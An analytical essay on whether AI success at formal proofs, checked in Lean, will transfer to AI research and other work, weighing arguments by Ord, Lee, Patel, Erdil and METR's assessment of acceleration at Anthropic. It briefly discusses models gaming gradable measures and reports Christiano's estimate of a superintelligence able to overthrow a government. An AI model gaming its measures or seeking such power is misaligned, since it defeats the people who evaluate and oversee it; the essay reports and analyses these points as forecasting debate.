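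In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

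Those lines are in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. The checker rejects a proof unless every step follows from an axiom, an assumption or an earlier result. Lee (2026) points out in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that this effectively turns mathematical reasoning into programming. A developer can reward a model for proving any statement written in Lean, even if nobody knows a proof yet. This removes the obstacle that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of R1's training. But the checker cannot check whether a statement is worth proving, or whether its Lean version matches what mathematicians meant.

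A checker also makes rare successes useful. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts at a proof succeeds. A system that makes 50,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will identify it. A lawyer with 50,000 draft contracts, five of them excellent, would have to read the drafts to find them.

Part of the success in mathematics comes from large-scale search, which helps much less in work that has no checker. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. With only $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open conjectures.

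The proofs are strong evidence of transfer to harder problems of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence of transfer to other subjects, because developers can train models directly to find valid proofs. Progress was uneven even within mathematics. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed AI's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. He said AI solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, essentially by brute force, but struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. He thinks it would have won a gold medal if the contest had included more geometry instead of two combinatorics problems.

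### Choosing the question

Toby Ord accepts that AI is beginning to automate proof. In a June 2026 reply to Anthropic, he argued that current training improves skills less when no program can grade them, and that these skills may plateau at a lower level. His *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, from August, applies a similar argument to mathematics itself.

Ord argues that automating proof would not automate mathematics, because mathematicians also have to choose questions and open new fields. More statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need some way to find the few that matter. Ord adds that there is no good benchmark, training data or verifiable reward for finding them. He therefore sees little reason to expect models to have this skill, unless they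 picked it up from mathematical texts or while learning to prove things.

History supports the idea that questions and concepts can be harder to find than proofs. According to Ord, someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord also tries to quantify how much of the work lies in the question. If a proposition takes 100 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true contains 99 of them, and the answer adds one. But this measures length rather than difficulty or value, and a pointless question of the same length would contain just as many bits. If the question asks for a proof, the proof counts as part of the answer. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and its shortened proof takes 76,000 lines, so almost all the bits are in the answer.

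The argument depends heavily on Ord's exception for skills that models pick up while learning to prove things. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to choose which intermediate results to try, and training rewards choices that lead to a proof. Some of that judgement might also help it choose larger questions. But a checker can show within hours whether an intermediate result helped, while Patel's interview with Sanderson suggests that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether models can ask good questions.

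Mathematicians also disagree about whether AI will surpass them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, is confident that AI will very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians do now, according to Lee's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (2026). Lee interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, and a fair number seemed to expect AI to complement human talent instead.

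### Work that developers cannot simulate

Timothy B. Lee compares the difference between mathematics and other work to the gap between simulation and reality in robotics. Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulation, where it could get years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike the floor, moves as the robot uses it. A small error in the simulated friction can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails in reality.

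Lee's argument for office work runs as follows:

1. RL can make a model superhuman at a task if developers can reproduce that task in training.
2. They can reproduce proofs and programs, which follow exact rules.
3. Almost every white-collar job involves other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate.
4. The alternatives in robotics are to collect human demonstrations or let the machine learn on the job, and both are much slower and more expensive. AI companies face similar difficulties.

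He concludes that AI will not cause massive disruption in most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Simulated people may be more useful than Lee suggests. Software already plays the customers in tests such as τ²-bench, and a developer could train a model on thousands of such conversations. But a simulated customer who is too easily satisfied could teach the model habits that fail with real customers. Lee offers no way to measure how accurate the simulation has to be for office work.

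He also assumes that a model must practise something close to a task to become good at it. The steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores over the past year casts some doubt on this, since developers are unlikely to have reproduced each client in training. But they may have trained models on similar projects, and the index measures the quality of finished work, not how well a model deals with a client.

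Programming fits Lee's argument less well than he suggests. Python has exact rules, but tests don't reproduce maintainers' judgement. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. This supports Lee's explanation of the gap, but suggests the gap in programming is wider than he says.

Sanderson gives another reason to doubt that we can learn much about office work from famous proofs. Speaking before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he described two forms it might take. In the first, a model connects fields it was already trained on. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once showed a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model trained on both fields could find such a link without a chance conversation. In the second form, a model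 builds a new body of theory, as mathematicians did over the centuries before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved.

Neither ability is quite what Patel needs when he tries to use AI as an editor. He can give a model the same video as often as he likes, but no program can reliably score whether a cut works, because that depends on his taste and his audience's reaction. Sanderson and Patel discuss this as a wider problem with fitting real-world tasks into RL environments.

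### From proofs to AI research

Patel agrees that current models are narrow. Yet Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives up his earlier view that superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument does not require skill at mathematics to transfer directly to other jobs:

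1. AI can become extremely good at well-defined problems whose solutions are easy to check.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, because researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model.
3. Better learning methods apply to almost every subject.
4. AI that is good at AI research will therefore make models better at everything, including work that is hard to grade.

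In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He points out that GPT-6 is also narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3.

He replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proved conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier. Researchers already knew that attention, one of its main components, was useful.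 Persistent AI systems that know every neighbouring field might find many such combinations of known ideas.

However, unlike checking a proof, testing a training method requires training a model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If 50,000 candidate ideas each need an experiment that takes a lot of computing power, the computing budget will limit how many can be tested. Judgement about which ideas to test then becomes valuable, and in *TASTE* even the best model was worse than people at choosing between research proposals.

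The claim that better methods apply everywhere is also ambiguous. Patel notes that researchers designed the transformer for translation and later found that it worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems before using them more widely. But AlphaZero's method worked for several games, and each game needed its own training run. A better method of that kind would make it cheaper to train a model for a new profession, but it would not provide the practice tasks or the grader. Patel's conclusion depends on AI researchers finding methods that work with little practice or without reliable scores, and success at proofs is weak evidence that they will.

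His evidence of faster research includes two companies' figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that, in one summer, the top tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 a day. These figures show that researchers rely on AI much more than before, but not how much sooner the companies reach a given result.

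### Whether anyone can define the right measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard first step of defining a measure that models can't game. She argued that this step requires its own data and environments, and that turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel replied that good measures already exist. For text prediction, researchers use the loss on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on:

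L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the N tokens of the text, and P is the probability the model assigned to each correct token. The loss is 1.39 if every correct token gets a probability of one quarter, and 0.69 if each gets one half. Patel also suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it can solve, and how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

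Using several measures makes gaming harder, because a trick that helps with one is unlikely to help with all of them. But Wu's concern is what happens once developers start optimising for a measure. METR (2026) noted in January that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so a test that does not overestimate real-world performance has to be more realistic than their own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

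ARC-AGI-3 shows that scores on a video-game measure like Patel's can rise sharply, and perhaps reflect a real gain in learning, without tracking progress at other work. Within the year, models went from near zero to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games (with the adapted setup), yet they still fell short of professionals on most freelance projects.

Patel's answer about data is also only partly convincing. He helped fund a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in text prediction than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

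This answers Wu's argument for text prediction but not for RL on office tasks. Those tasks depend on outside experts, whose work suppliers already struggle to check. For a model to learn what a good legal settlement looks like, someone still has to supply that judgement or find a substitute for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research skills are also getting harder to measure.

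### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The strongest evidence that Patel's feedback loop has begun comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, examining internal data and conducting about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent progress with that between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

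| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress rose from 1 to 2 units a year, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 units. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

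Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos but otherwise did not change speed. The unreleased models make that account hard to maintain. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

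METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which Lee also expects fast progress. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index focuses on verifiable tasks, but it also cites evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The assessment therefore supports Patel's claim that AI can speed up AI research, but provides little evidence for or against his claim that the benefits will reach work that is hard to grade.

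AI also contributed mainly by assisting researchers. METR heard of signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### Why Ege Erdil expects a slower course

Ege Erdil, who helped make Mechanize's case for more varied environments, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the November discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks AI will probably surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance of that at around 20%.

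They disagree mainly about what would happen if computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Better AI would use these resources more efficiently to improve AI again. For an explosion of ability, this loop would have to continue through many improvements before it ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak for high confidence, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance within three years.

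Even if AI speeds up research, each new generation of AI may take longer to develop than the last if the amount of research required grows faster than research speed. Suppose each generation doubles research speed, but the next requires 1.5 times as much research. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next will take 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the one after that 6.75. If each generation instead requires 2.5 times as much research as the last, the times grow to 15 and then 18.75 months.

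Several economists and writers expect AI progress to get much harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. Ramez Naam argued in September that further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration then, but METR's November findings make that claim harder to defend.

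METR's assessment does not settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but computation may have kept growing at its old rate, and that growth may have been necessary for the progress METR measured. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the assessment.

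Erdil's argument also has a weakness, because a lack of good evidence for an explosion is not evidence that progress will be slow. A date of 2040 requires a lasting obstacle, such as the cost of experiments or the difficulty of learning from the physical world. Erdil has long distrusted forecasts that just extend recent trends. But in a 2025 interview, Patel asked Erdil why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, so Erdil seems to have moved the forecast much earlier since then.

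### Forecasts to check in 2027

The participants have made several predictions that people can check in 2027 or soon afterwards.

| Forecast | Who made it | What it would suggest if it came true |
|---|---|---|
| AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 (slightly more likely than not) | Kokotajlo | Gradable parts of research were enough to automate the whole, as Patel expects |
| AI can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, by next year | Erdil | Models learn unfamiliar games well, if developers did not train on each one |
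| Robots do simple household tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed by next year | Erdil | The gap between simulation and reality is easier to close than Lee thinks |
| No massive disruption of most other professions in 2027 or 2028 | Lee | Progress in mathematics and code is not spreading quickly to other work |

Success at video games would not favour Patel over Erdil, because Erdil expects AI to master them and still gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. How long a model takes to learn a new game would be more informative than whether it eventually wins. Success at laundry would count more clearly against Lee, who names folding a T-shirt as a task that developers cannot yet reproduce well enough in training. But a robot that learned the task from thousands of human demonstrations would fit his argument, which allows for slower and more expensive methods.

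A year without mass disruption would not prove that training had failed to transfer to other work, because firms need time to change how they operate, and customers or regulators may insist that a person do the work. A better test of Lee's view would measure how well one model did a job such as sales, with real clients, before and after its developer improved only its mathematics and programming.

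The important evidence for Patel's view would be a new learning method, found largely by AI, that improved work its developers had not graded or practised. Faster growth on AECI alone would not be enough. If no such method appears by the end of 2027, that would count only slightly against him, since his deadline is 2030, but more heavily against the shortest forecasts. In mid-November, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

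Ord does not say when AI will start asking important questions, but he says it might happen very quickly. Mathematicians could watch for this by recording which new questions and definitions AI produced without a human prompt, and whether other mathematicians were still using them a year later.
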